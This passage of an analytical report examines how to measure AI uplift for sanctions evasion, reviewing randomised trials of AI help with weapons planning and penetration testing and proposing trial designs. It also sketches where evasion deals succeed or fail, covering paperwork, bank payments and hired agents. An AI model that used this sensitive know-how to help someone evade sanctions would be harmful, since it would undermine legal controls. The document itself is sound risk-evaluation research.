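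Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts without AI for four sets of questions, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may understate what they know. Language models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices sometimes ignored or spoiled a good answer.

Hong's trial and Zhang's trial used models from about the same period, so the tasks, rather than better AI, can explain why one found almost no uplift and the other found a great deal. A language model can answer a hard question, and the user can copy the reply. In the laboratory, the user also has to choose the right bottle and keep cells alive for weeks.

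### Amazon's trial

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published the largest trial so far, with 527 participants. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has the most explicit criteria for whom to include. The researchers set a minimum and maximum level of education in each field, and vetted more than 2,000 volunteers to find people within that range.

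| Field | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished degree major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in a relevant life science | An unfinished degree major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Radiological | One completed college-level course that covers radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field, with relevant coursework |
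| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

Gupta and colleagues excluded people below the floor because they thought such people couldn't act on a model's instructions and would fail at many other points anyway. They set no floor for the nuclear scenario because it was mainly about theft and smuggling, which no ordinary course prepares anyone for.

They give two reasons for leaving out people above the ceiling. First, skilled people can already plan an attack, so including them would mix existing ability with uplift and inflate the result. Second, most safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model enables people who previously posed no credible threat, which experts' results don't show.

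The first reason for excluding skilled people is weak. A randomised trial would place them in both groups, so their existing ability would largely cancel out. Including them could just as easily lower the average gain, if they had less to learn. The second reason is better, but it applies only if the concern is new attackers. The test would not detect a model that made existing experts much more effective.

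Each participant received a target, a budget and a page about the attacker they were to imitate, and wrote a plan covering every stage from getting materials to avoiding arrest. The researchers divided participants into three groups of similar size:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A, crossover | Plans without the model | Revises the same plan with the model |
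| B, control only | Plans without the model | Takes no part |
| C, treatment only | Plans with the model | Takes no part |

Gupta and colleagues write that the groups without the model got a search engine "instead", so it is unclear whether the people with the model could search the internet too. If they couldn't, the trial measured the effect of replacing a search engine with a model, whereas U is the effect of adding a model to everything in *b*.

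### Generative and revisionist uplift

This design produces two measures. Generative uplift is the gain from using a model to make a plan from nothing, and revisionist uplift is the gain from using it to improve a plan that already exists. If Y is the average score that a group's plans received, then

Generative uplift = Y(C, day 1) − Y(A and B, day 1)

Revisionist uplift = Y(A, day 2) − Y(A, day 1)

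The distinction is useful because a beginner with no plan and someone with a working draft need different help. But the measure of revisionist uplift is less reliable. Generative uplift compares different people who had the same amount of time, while revisionist uplift compares the same people before and after they got both the model and four more hours. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the trial can't separate the model's effect from that of the extra time.

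Suppose a first draft scores 4 out of 10 and the version revised with the model scores 6, but four more hours with only a search engine would have raised the score to 5.5. The trial would report an uplift of two points, although the model contributed only half a point. A second control group that revised without the model would have fixed this.

At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. They rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage and estimated its chance of success, then judged the plan as a whole. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure showed both a generative and a revisionist gain, and each gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and at least 10% of the scale. Requiring both kinds of gain offers some protection against the extra-time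 problem.

### Uplift in one field out of four

Only the radiological field met this standard.

| Field | Material uplift | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance that a plan made with the model would reach delivery | Share of past cases that got that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
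| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The chemical results show most clearly that good answers don't necessarily produce uplift. Experts rated 69% of the model's instruction in chemistry as expert-level, slightly more than in the radiological field, yet participants' chemical plans were not materially better than plans made with a search engine. When participants revised an existing plan, it improved somewhat operationally but not technically.

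Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological result as mainly a technical gain in plans written from scratch, and elsewhere as only "slightly above" the threshold. Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model from the start a 28% chance of reaching delivery, but revised plans only a 17% chance. People who had already written a weak plan may have kept too much of it.

The last two columns of the table show a separate test of whether plans are reliable enough to worry about. This test has no control group, so it doesn't measure uplift. Its threshold is also lowest where past attackers have usually failed. For example, the radiological threshold is 7% because only three of 42 known plots got as far as using a weapon.

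The requirement for a gain of 10% of the scale has a similar quirk, because it makes uplift harder to confirm where success is rare. Technical experts gave biological plans made with the model a 7% chance of reaching delivery, so the gain on that measure couldn't have reached ten percentage points even if the control group's plans had no chance. The biological plans could still have met the requirement on other measures, such as accuracy. But a rise from 1% to 7% would fall short, though it might matter a good deal for a weapon that could kill thousands.

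These percentages are experts' opinions about plans that nobody carried out, and the experts disagreed. For biological plans, technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average, while operational experts put it at about 20%. Blind scoring stops experts from favouring one group, but it doesn't show which panel is right.

The model was an unreleased version, so the result doesn't describe a product that people can use. Amazon responded to the radiological finding by training the model on examples of the problem and updating its filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

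### A trial of computer hacking

Hacking resembles sanctions evasion more than weapons work does, because much of it happens on a computer and the hacker has to get past defences that someone else runs. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a controlled trial of penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent, while the other could use no language model. Everyone had eight hours, the same equipment and an identical copy of the target network.

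This design is attractive because the target is a practice network, which an intruder either gets into or doesn't. The researchers can therefore observe success directly instead of asking experts how likely it seems. Participants could also choose their own route and report as many weaknesses as they found, which is closer to real work than answering set questions.

The researchers also tried the agent without a person, and it failed to gain a foothold on any machine inside the network. A person still improved the results here, whereas Zhang's novices often did worse than the model they were using. The agent ran on a cheap, widely available model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so a stronger one might have got further alone.

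### Populations and control conditions

The trials differ a lot in their participants but much less in what they compare AI with. Every weapons-related trial gave its control group internet access, and none gave that group a paid specialist to do the work.

| Trial | Comparison population | Control condition | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams of three researchers with relevant experience | English-language internet, no dark web | Write an attack plan over seven weeks |
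| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Internet and existing knowledge | Answer five research questions in up to five hours |
| Anthropic | Groups of eight to ten hired participants | Basic internet resources | Draft an acquisition plan in up to two days |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Ten laboratory employees with no bench experience | Internet, plus staff help when stuck | Complete a three-day experiment in two attempts |
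| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with minimal laboratory experience | Internet, with no way to message anyone | Complete five laboratory tasks in eight weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices, 47 of them with technical training | Internet search without AI summaries | Answer hard questions and solve computing problems |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people between an educational floor and ceiling | A search engine | Write an attack plan in six hours, or revise one in four |
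| *Beyond Automation* | 40 publicly recruited people in matched pairs | The same equipment, no language model | Attack a practice network for eight hours |

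## Do those comparison groups fit sanctions evasion?

Beginners with internet access are a fair stand-in for a small evader who works alone and has nobody to ask, but a poor one for a network like A7 or a Moscow importer who can hire an agent. There were good reasons for most of the choices made in the weapons trials, but several of those reasons depend on features of weapons that sanctions evasion doesn't share.

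### Novices and the people who move the money

Established networks move most of the money that investigators know about. FinCEN traced over $17 billion through A7's sub-agents in 18 months, while Dmitrii Ovsiannikov's case in London involved £130,000. It would take about 100,000 cases of that size to match A7. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because agencies go after large networks first and some of A7's clients weren't evading sanctions. Still, it seems implausible that investigators have missed 100,000 people who, like Ovsiannikov, managed without a network.

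Gupta and colleagues left experts out of their trial because most safety frameworks focus on whether a model creates new attackers. That focus makes sense for weapons, where very few capable attackers exist and one more could kill thousands of people. Sanctions evasion is already common, and its harm builds up over many deals. If AI raised A7's traced volume by 1%, the extra $170 million would equal about 1,000 cases like Ovsiannikov's. So a trial with novices can help a company decide whether its model creates new evaders, but it can't show how much AI adds to evasion overall.

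A company that added sanctions evasion to its safety framework would also have to decide how much extra evasion it could accept, since the starting level is far from zero. Companies have made little progress on this even for catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

Even for novices, education is the wrong thing to match. Gupta and colleagues chose most of their participants by the science courses they had taken, but two people with the same business degree can differ greatly in their ability to evade sanctions if one has worked for a freight forwarder and controls three company bank accounts.

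The nuclear part of their trial comes closest to sanctions evasion. Participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain nuclear material and take it across a border. Experts on crime and security gave the plans a 14% chance of success on average, whether participants had used the model from the start or only to revise. But stealing uranium has little in common with ordering a spindle, and the smuggler's plan did not have to pass a bank's checks.

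### What if the control group could hire an agent?

An importer in Moscow can hire a professional facilitator instead of relying on a search engine. Suppose she would succeed 20% of the time with a search engine, 35% if she also had a chatbot, and 90% with a facilitator. A trial that compared only the first two options would report an uplift of 15 percentage points. But if she would have hired the facilitator anyway, and the chatbot adds nothing to the facilitator's work, her uplift is zero.

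Some would-be evaders can't find, afford or trust an agent, though. Finding one seems to be the smallest obstacle, since seven of the nine firms that reporters approached on Telegram were eager to help. Cost is a modest obstacle, because agents charge a few per cent of the payment for ordinary goods. Trust is the most serious, because an agent could steal the money or, if the customer lives in London or Kansas, talk to the police. If 30% of would-be evaders can't use an agent for one of these reasons and the rest would hire one, the average uplift in the example is 4.5 points instead of 15.

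The search-engine control is therefore right for some evaders and too weak for others, and nobody has estimated how many fall into each group.

Researchers can give a control group more than internet access. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and learned that some studies had given their control groups human experts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to justify their choice of control condition, and the options it lists include no tool, a different tool and standard practice. Standard practice for many Moscow importers is to hire an agent.

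An agent and a chatbot may also work better together than apart. A chatbot could help a customer write to agents in another language or spot offers that look fraudulent, much as North Korea's IT workers used one to write appeals for people to host their laptops. A trial that blocks messaging, as Hong's laboratory trial did, can't detect this kind of help. To measure it, researchers would have to make agents available to both groups.

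Even with an internet-only control group, researchers must decide how much AI-generated material to allow. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, notes that some developers limit the group to roughly the internet of 2023, to exclude pages and search results written by AI. That suits a study of AI as a whole, but not a study of what a new chatbot adds for an evader in 2026, whose search engine already includes AI.

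### People who work together

Most of the trials tested people one at a time, but members of a facilitator network divide the work. Testing individuals could overstate the uplift because it excludes help from colleagues. For example, a North Korean programmer with poor English could already turn to the team's best English speaker. It could also miss benefits that exist only in a large organisation, such as keeping the details of 300 shell companies consistent.

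The main argument for testing people individually is that a trial gets more information from the same number of people. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to randomise whole groups where participants influence one another, but if each team produces one result, 500 people in teams of five yield 100 results instead of 500. With a success rate near 50%, the smallest gain the trial could reliably detect would grow from about 13 percentage points to about 28. The RAND trial of attack planning used teams, but only 12 of them.

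This is a minor fault for small evaders, who mostly act alone or with relatives, but a serious one for networks. Putting strangers into teams for a day would only partly fix it, because facilitators may have worked together for years and know whom they can trust with the money.

### Marks for plans that nobody carries out

Sanctions evasion succeeds only when a bank pays and the goods arrive, but in several of the weapons trials, experts graded written plans. Gupta and colleagues accept that this is artificial but argue that it is unavoidable, because nobody can be allowed to carry out an attack plan. The same is true of a plan to break sanctions. Still, many of the specialists McCaslin and colleagues interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* found paper exercises "highly dubious" as a substitute for real threats.

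Under the marking rules in Gupta's trial, a plan could score better without becoming much more likely to work. Experts judged each stage as if the earlier stages had succeeded, and a large enough gain at one stage could count as material uplift. Suppose a plan for the spindle has a 90% chance of success at three of its five jobs, 50% at paperwork and 10% at payment. If the jobs are independent, the whole deal has a 3.6% chance. A model that raises paperwork to 90% improves that stage by 40 points but raises the chance of a completed deal only to 6.6%. The experts also rated each plan as a whole, which helps if they know how often banks refuse.

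Someone who only reads a plan can also miss mistakes that would stop a person trying to follow it. While preparing their laboratory trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. An expert grading the same instruction on paper might not have noticed the mistake.

Grading written work makes more sense for sanctions evasion than for weapons in one respect, because some of the writing is used in the transaction itself. A bank reads the invoice and the customer's answers to its questions. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or wordy text without any real gain in skill, but if fluent text reassures a compliance officer, it helps the evader. Scores from people who check such documents for a living could therefore be decent evidence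 about paperwork, though they would reveal little about payment or transport.

### More deals, cheaper deals and fewer mistakes

Most of the trials measure how well someone does a task once or twice. If a network already completes 95% of its deals, AI can raise that success rate by at most five percentage points. But if AI lets the same staff handle 1,200 deals a year instead of 1,000, completed deals rise from 950 to 1,140 at the same 95% success rate. A trial that measured only the success rate would show no uplift.

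A single success is the right outcome to measure for a weapon that could kill thousands. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the choice of outcome should be based on a clear description of the attacker. For an unskilled loner who wants to cause a disturbance, the outcome might be whether the person finishes the procedure. For someone who wants to poison particular people, it might be the amount of toxin produced. By the same reasoning, one delivered spindle is a good measure for a small evader, but yearly volume and cost per deal are better measures for a network.

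Researchers could record time and cost fairly easily. Serious mistakes are much harder to study because they are rare. If AI reduced them from one in 1,000 documents to one in 10,000, a trial would need roughly 11,000 documents from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

Short trials also leave little time for practice. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often fail to distinguish how well users can do a task with AI today from how well they will do it after several years of getting better at using it. A network that makes 2,000 payments a day gets plenty of practice, so a one-day trial could underestimate what its staff will eventually gain.

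### The few who gain most

If 100 people get a chatbot and five of them each raise their chance of success by 60 percentage points while the other 95 gain nothing, the average uplift is only three points. Paskov and colleagues warn that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than average effects.

But averages are what a trial can measure reliably. Nobody can observe the same person doing the same deal for the first time both with and without AI, so the results alone don't identify the five who gained. A researcher who checks enough subgroups will also find one that, by chance, seems to have gained, so *Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming the subgroups in advance. It also estimates that testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many participants as testing whether it helps on average. Gupta's trial had about 130 people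 in each field, so by that estimate each field would have needed as many people as the whole trial.

Averages are particularly misleading for sanctions evasion because access varies so much between evaders. But researchers can use these differences to guess beforehand who might gain most, since a firm's bank accounts are easier to identify than a talent for using chatbots. A trading firm with accounts and suppliers but no experience of evasion is a good candidate.

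### Is a professional more like someone revising a plan?

Gupta's trial measured generative uplift, the gain from writing a new plan, and revisionist uplift, the gain from improving an existing one. Revisionist uplift is closer to a professional's situation, because a facilitator already has companies, accounts and forms that work and wants to know what AI can improve. A7, for example, added GPT-4o to a payment business that people had designed.

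The distinction matters because the two kinds of uplift can differ a lot. Gupta and colleagues report that in at least one field the two moved in opposite directions, both by statistically significant amounts. A trial that starts everyone from scratch could therefore give the wrong answer even on whether AI helps or hinders a professional.

Their operational experts, who judged things like whether the police would stop the plot, often preferred the revised plans. The table gives their average estimates of the chance that a plan would reach delivery.

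| Field | Written with the model from the start | Revised with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 17% | 28% |
| Biological | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 14% | 14% |

These figures are suggestive, since much of a facilitator's job is avoiding notice. But the people who revised their plans had ten hours in total instead of six, which could explain the whole difference. The nuclear scenario, the only one about smuggling, showed no difference.

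Someone revising a plan in a trial is also still a beginner, and the plan is a few hours old. A facilitator's method may have worked hundreds of times, so it probably has fewer faults for a model to correct. But a professional can recognise and ignore bad advice, which could make AI more useful to her than to a novice. She can also learn from failures, for example by changing her paperwork after a bank rejects a payment, while the participants had only their first drafts to work from. Much of what a professional would like to improve isn't written down, such as how many accounts she has and which banks trust her.

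### Nobody can recruit a representative sample

Researchers can't recruit real facilitators to replace the novices, because a facilitator who volunteered would be admitting to crimes. Those in prison may not be typical, since they got caught, and nobody has a list of the others to compare them with. A volunteer also couldn't use her bank accounts in the trial, and she wouldn't risk prison for what she did in it.

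Weapons researchers have the same problem. Paskov and colleagues explain that studies of malicious users have to rely on substitutes such as students and professionals, who have different motives and work under different constraints. Even law-abiding professionals can be too expensive, so one researcher they interviewed, who studied AI in legal work, had to recruit law students instead of practising lawyers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that organisations sometimes use their own employees, who may have more technical skill than many of the people they represent.

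Trials can still be useful, because a sample only has to resemble evaders in the ways that affect uplift. McCaslin and colleagues note that researchers have to make assumptions about which characteristics matter most. For sanctions evasion, these are probably experience of international trade, access to institutions and the chance to hire help. Researchers can recruit people with lawful trading jobs, who have the experience, and simulate the access and hired help by giving them imaginary accounts and agents.

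Motivation is harder to reproduce. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests pay that suits participants' skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Bonuses can work like a facilitator's commission, but participants may still take risks that a real evader would avoid, because a trial can't reproduce the fear of arrest.

The choice of task can limit what a trial shows as much as the choice of people. One of the researchers told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on the others. A trial that tested only invoice writing could show no uplift even if AI were very good at finding sellers.

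### When the baseline is too strong

If researchers used only professionals as the baseline, they could make the opposite mistake. AI would look harmless if it added nothing to existing networks, even if it had led many new people to evade sanctions on a small scale.

Suppose 100 small evaders attempt a deal each year without AI, and 10% succeed. With AI, 1,000 attempt one and 12% succeed, so completed deals rise from 10 to 120. A trial with professionals would show no uplift, and one with novices would show an uplift of two percentage points. Neither would measure the extra 900 attempts, which account for 108 of the 110 additional deals.

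AI may also change who tries to evade sanctions, but the novice trial can't measure this because everyone in both groups is told to attempt the task. This weakens the claim that novice trials show who becomes newly able to do harm.

A strong baseline also leaves little room for improvement. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, and suggest making a task harder by limiting the time or mislabelling samples. Professionals would probably complete an ordinary deal without AI, so a trial that measured only completion would find little uplift however much AI helped them. Making the deal harder would help only if the difficulty were realistic, such as the network having just lost its accounts at a major bank.

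AI companies have a reason to prefer strong baselines, which make their models look safer. According to Stelling and colleagues, several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. A company that compared its model only with the best facilitators in Moscow could similarly justify releasing almost any model.

### When would more small evaders matter?

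If each of the 110 additional deals is worth $50,000, they total $5.5 million, about 0.03% of what FinCEN traced through A7's sub-agents. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the sanctions.

| Purpose | When more small evaders would matter | When they would not |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a state's income | There are tens of thousands of them | They move millions of dollars while networks move billions |
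| Denying it scarce goods | They obtain parts that the networks can't | They replace deliveries that the networks would have made |
| Freezing a person's assets | Many small payments release much of the fortune | The payments cover living costs and the fortune stays frozen |

Small deals matter most clearly when goods are scarce. Suppose a sanctioned country's factories need 500 spindles a year and the networks can deliver only 300. Another 110 spindles would fill more than half the gap, although their total price is trivial by international trade standards. If the networks could already deliver all 500, the same 110 deals would change only who earned the commission.

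More small evaders could also affect enforcement. In the example, AI increases failed attempts from 90 to 880. Some of these would give banks and investigators useful leads, but they would also take up staff time that might otherwise go to investigating networks. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. An agency that judged the problem by its number of cases could easily conclude that evasion had become ten times worse when the flow of goods had hardly changed.

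The new evaders might matter most as recruits for the networks. An honest trading firm has a bank account with a clean history, the kind of access that A7 and the Iranian networks worked to get. If AI helped a few hundred such firms through their first illegal deal, a network could later hire some of them as sub-agents, and they might then move far more money for the network than they had for themselves.

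## How could uplift for sanctions evasion be measured?

Researchers could measure uplift for sanctions evasion without anyone breaking a sanction, but no single study could cover both shopkeepers and networks like A7.

### Designing a study in five steps

Before collecting any data, researchers would have to make five choices.

1. Name the actor. The description should include the actor's bank accounts, trading experience and willingness to let someone else know about the deal.
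2. Name the best alternative to AI. Researchers can learn what similar people have used from court files and interviews.
3. Choose the job. A study of paperwork is much easier to run than a study of a whole deal.
4. Choose the outcome, such as one delivered spindle or a network's yearly volume, and decide in advance how large a change would matter.
5. Describe the defence, meaning the bank, seller or customs check that the actor has to pass.

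A country's official rating is a poor guide to the defences an evader would face there. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared three of FATF's grades for each country with how company-formation firms there treated customers. Even the most informative grade explained less than 4% of the variation in that treatment, so researchers would do better to test the particular bank or firm.

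*Principles and Guidelines* gives a one-sentence template for reporting a result. It covers the population, task, type of AI access, effect size, comparison and study period. An invented example is "Among former freight clerks preparing customs forms, access to the model cut the time per form by 40%, compared with their usual software, over two weeks." A study of sanctions evasion should also describe the defence, which the template leaves out.

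The choice of alternative matters most, and it depends on the actor.

| Actor | Search engine only | Hired agent | Existing staff and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer in Moscow with one banned order | Too weak, unless no agent is affordable or trustworthy | Best match | Rarely applies |
| Individual under sanctions in London | Best match for someone working alone | Only if the person would risk telling an agent | Doesn't apply |
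| Honest trading firm tempted after losing a market | Too weak | Needed if the firm would hire an agent | Best match if it would use its own staff |
| Sanctioned company that buys a network's services | Too weak | Best match, at the network's usual fee | Only for work it does itself |
| Facilitator network | Far too weak | Only for work it contracts out | Best match |

Even a well-designed trial does not measure changes in the number of people who attempt a deal. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk of misuse into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It estimates each factor first without AI, then with it. For sanctions evasion, the number of actors may be the hardest to estimate, since nobody counts the people who considered a banned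 deal and dropped it.

### What would AI save a network?

Suppose a network charges 3% of a deal's value, which is close to what payment agents charged in 2025. The other numbers in this example are invented. Clerical work makes up 10% of the network's costs, and AI cuts that work by 80%, so total costs fall by 8%. If the network's costs equal its fee, the saving as a share of the deal's value is

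3% × 10% × 80% = 0.24%

On a $50,000 payment, the network charges $1,500 and saves $120. If its costs are only half the fee, it saves $60. The client gains only if the network passes on some of the saving.

Volume could change much more than cost. If AI cut the time a clerk spends on each payment to a fifth, a network limited only by a shortage of clerks could handle five times as many payments. But if its bank accounts could take only 10% more money before someone asked questions, volume would rise by 10%. Cost data alone wouldn't show this difference, so researchers should also record how much spare capacity the accounts have.

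Murray and colleagues describe research on cyberattacks that treats any step using at least 10% of an attacker's resources as a bottleneck, then measures how much AI reduces the resources that step needs. By that rule, clerical work in this example would only just qualify. Opening a bank account might not qualify, because it can take few resources even if most deals fail at that step. Murray and colleagues themselves put more weight on each step's chance of success, which suits sanctions evasion better.

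### What would AI add for someone working alone?

Now suppose a trader already owns a company and wants to get one spindle to the sanctioned factory. The trader has to find a seller, prepare the paperwork, make the payment and arrange transport. With invented chances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, and independent steps, the whole deal succeeds 2% of the time:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02

If AI raises the first two chances to 0.9 and 0.7, the result is

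0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.063

The uplift is 4.3 percentage points. Even perfect help with the first two steps could raise success to only 10%, because payment and transport would still fail as often as before.

If the trader can afford an agent who succeeds 60% of the time, the option of working alone with AI adds nothing, because it succeeds only 6.3% of the time. But if AI helped the trader avoid a few dishonest agents and raised the success rate from 60% to 63%, that gain would be almost as large as the gain AI gives someone working alone.

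A high enough agent's fee can make working alone more profitable. Suppose a delivered spindle earns the trader $10,000 before the fee, a failed deal costs nothing extra, and the agent charges a share of the $50,000 payment whether or not the deal succeeds. At a 3% fee, the trader earns an average of $4,500 by hiring the agent, compared with $630 working alone with AI and $200 working alone without it. Working alone becomes more profitable than hiring the agent once the fee passes about 10.7% if the trader uses AI, or 11.6% if not.

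At a fee between those two, a chatbot would lead the trader to drop the agent, cutting the chance of delivering the spindle from 60% to 6.3%. The trader would earn slightly more on average, but the factory would get far fewer spindles. This is somewhat plausible, since agents charged up to 12% in early 2024. A trial that let participants choose whether to hire an agent could detect such a switch.

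### Trying again

An evader who fails once may try again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, treats the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts as an optimistic measure of ability and the chance of succeeding every time as a pessimistic one. A trader who needs one spindle only has to succeed once, but a network needs almost every payment to succeed, because one rejected payment can expose a sub-agent.

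The benefit of trying again depends on why the earlier attempt failed. Another attempt might work if a bank refused the payment because of a passing doubt, but not if the trader will never have a usable account. The table compares these cases using the same hypothetical probabilities.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% | 6.3% | 4.3 |
| Ten attempts, all independent | 18% | 48% | 30 |
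| Ten attempts, if a fifth of traders have a usable account and the rest never will | 13% | 20% | 7 |

A trial with one attempt per person couldn't show whether AI's uplift over ten attempts was 30 points or 7, because the trial would give the same result in both cases. Researchers should allow several attempts and record why each failure happened.

### When one step affects the next

In practice, the steps are rarely independent. Suppose 40% of traders produce sound paperwork, and banks accept 40% of payments with sound paperwork and none without it. Both steps then succeed 16% of the time. A trial that tested payment separately, with a typical mix of good and bad papers, would find that banks accept 16% of payments. Multiplying this by the 40% for paperwork would give 6.4%, which is too low because the bad papers are counted twice. Murray and colleagues avoid steps that can fail for the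 same reason as an earlier one.

Testing steps separately is still attractive because it gives a lot of information from few attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) discusses a test in which researchers gave AI models a four-stage task. They ran each model ten times at every stage, from a prepared starting point, and every run failed. They calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for each model's chance of completing the whole task. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have ruled out only success rates above about 9%.

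The stricter limit holds only if the prepared starting points resemble the ones a model would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites evidence that estimates of this kind can be too low. For the spindle, researchers could have most participants attempt separate steps and a smaller group attempt the whole deal, then check whether the results agree.

### A trial with harmless tasks

When planning their laboratory trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good task should be safe, realistic, too hard for most people to finish without AI, divisible into stages and possible to score objectively. A lawful but awkward export would meet most of these conditions. Participants could receive an imaginary order for a spindle that needs a licence, then find a seller, prepare the papers, persuade a bank to make the payment and book the transport. People following written rules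 would play the seller and the bank.

Much of this work is the same in legal and illegal trade, so the trial could measure it without teaching anyone to deceive a bank. Measuring how well people hide a buyer would take a separate trial, which could be set in a fictional country with invented laws. The model's knowledge of actual sanctions law would be useless there, so that trial might understate how much the model adds.

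Researchers could randomly assign participants to four groups:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody to hire | Search engine | Search engine and model |
| Can hire an agent | Search engine and agent | Search engine, agent and model |

An experienced freight forwarder could play the agent, charge a fee from the participant's budget and occasionally cheat. The top row would measure uplift for someone with nobody to ask, and the bottom row for someone who can buy help. The bottom row would also show whether people with a model stop hiring the agent.

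Measuring uplift for a network needs a different trial. Teams of former trade-finance and compliance staff could take over an imaginary payment firm with existing companies, forms and software, and half the teams could get an AI model. Over two weeks, researchers would count the payments completed, hours worked, mistakes and questions from the bank. Former compliance staff know how banks check payments, so their paperwork may be better than a real facilitator's, which would leave AI less to improve. They also owe confidentiality to their old employers, so researchers couldn't ask them for real customer files or a particular bank's alert settings.

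Specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that study participants often use AI less than researchers expect, and sometimes rely on it too much. Some don't realise, for instance, that they can upload a photograph of their work. Training participants to use the model helps if the aim is to measure how much AI could add for a skilled user, but it could overstate what an ordinary shopkeeper would gain.

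Researchers should report the effect of having access to AI separately from the effect of using it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) did this in an experiment with customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba. Using the AI assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. But it had almost no effect on the measure of whether the problem had been solved, probably because Alibaba's rules on what staff could do for a customer stayed the same. AI could similarly improve a trader's emails but do little to help them evade sanctions if they still have the same bank account.

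An independent ethics board should review any such trial, and participants should know what they are agreeing to. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend this even where the law doesn't require it. They also warn against paying people so much that they feel unable to refuse.

### Invented files for real bank reviewers

Researchers could create files for imaginary trading companies, some honest and some not, and have people prepare the documents with or without AI. Bank reviewers who didn't know which were which would then accept, question or reject each file. This would test whether AI-assisted paperwork gets past a human check, which is probably the most useful thing to learn about professional networks.

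Regulators already use invented data in a similar way. According to the trade body UK Finance, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began rolling out a tool in 2022 to test firms' sanctions-screening software with synthetic data. The trade publication A-Team Insight reports that systems tested by the FCA identified the right sanctioned party in 90% of alerts involving exact matches. It also reports that 76% of the firms the FCA assessed screened names at least daily, so a study's findings at one bank may not apply to another.

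Good files are hard to make. An FCA report (2026) on synthetic money-laundering data lists challenges that include balancing realism with privacy and keeping the data internally coherent. An invented company whose invoices don't match its payments would fail for a reason unrelated to AI. The law firm TLT concludes from the same report that synthetic data is useful for experiments but can't replace testing in real conditions.

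Reviewers may also be more suspicious than usual if they know that half the files are fraudulent. To avoid this, a bank could mix a few invented files into their normal work, provided staff had agreed to unannounced tests and the bank could stop the files from triggering real payments or reports to the authorities. Researchers shouldn't just average the reviewers' decisions, because an evader who can apply to several banks may need only one reviewer to accept a file, even if four others reject it.

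### Approaching real firms

Testing a real firm avoids much of this artificiality but usually involves deceiving someone. Allred and colleagues asked firms to form confidential companies, much as the 2012 shell-company experiment had. They argued that the deception was acceptable because each reply took only five to ten minutes, the public benefit was large, nobody was harmed and an honest survey would have produced biased answers. They removed the firms' identities from the data and stopped before any companies were formed.

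Stopping early probably didn't distort the results much. In an earlier study, one of the researchers followed 45 firms to the final step and set up three companies in his own name. None of the firms changed its requirements. A larger problem is that the sample favoured firms that are easy to find online, which the researchers expected to follow the rules more closely than hidden firms.

Researchers could repeat the experiment, randomly choosing whether each firm receives an email written by a person or by AI. This would directly test whether AI gets better replies from real firms. Any improvement would probably be modest, since ordinary emails already worked well in 2012, and the test would cover only the first inquiry.

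Not everyone accepts the ethical argument. Desposato's *Subjects and Scholars’ Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* surveyed scholars and members of the public about hypothetical studies, and both groups reacted badly to deception and to experiments without consent. In some cases, half the respondents said they would rather not be in a typical field experiment without their consent. An ethics board might still approve a short email to a company, but it should weigh these objections.

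Asking a payment agent to handle banned goods would be harder to justify than the requests for confidentiality that Allred and colleagues made. Those requests didn't themselves violate international standards, but a researcher who tried to arrange a prohibited shipment might commit a crime.

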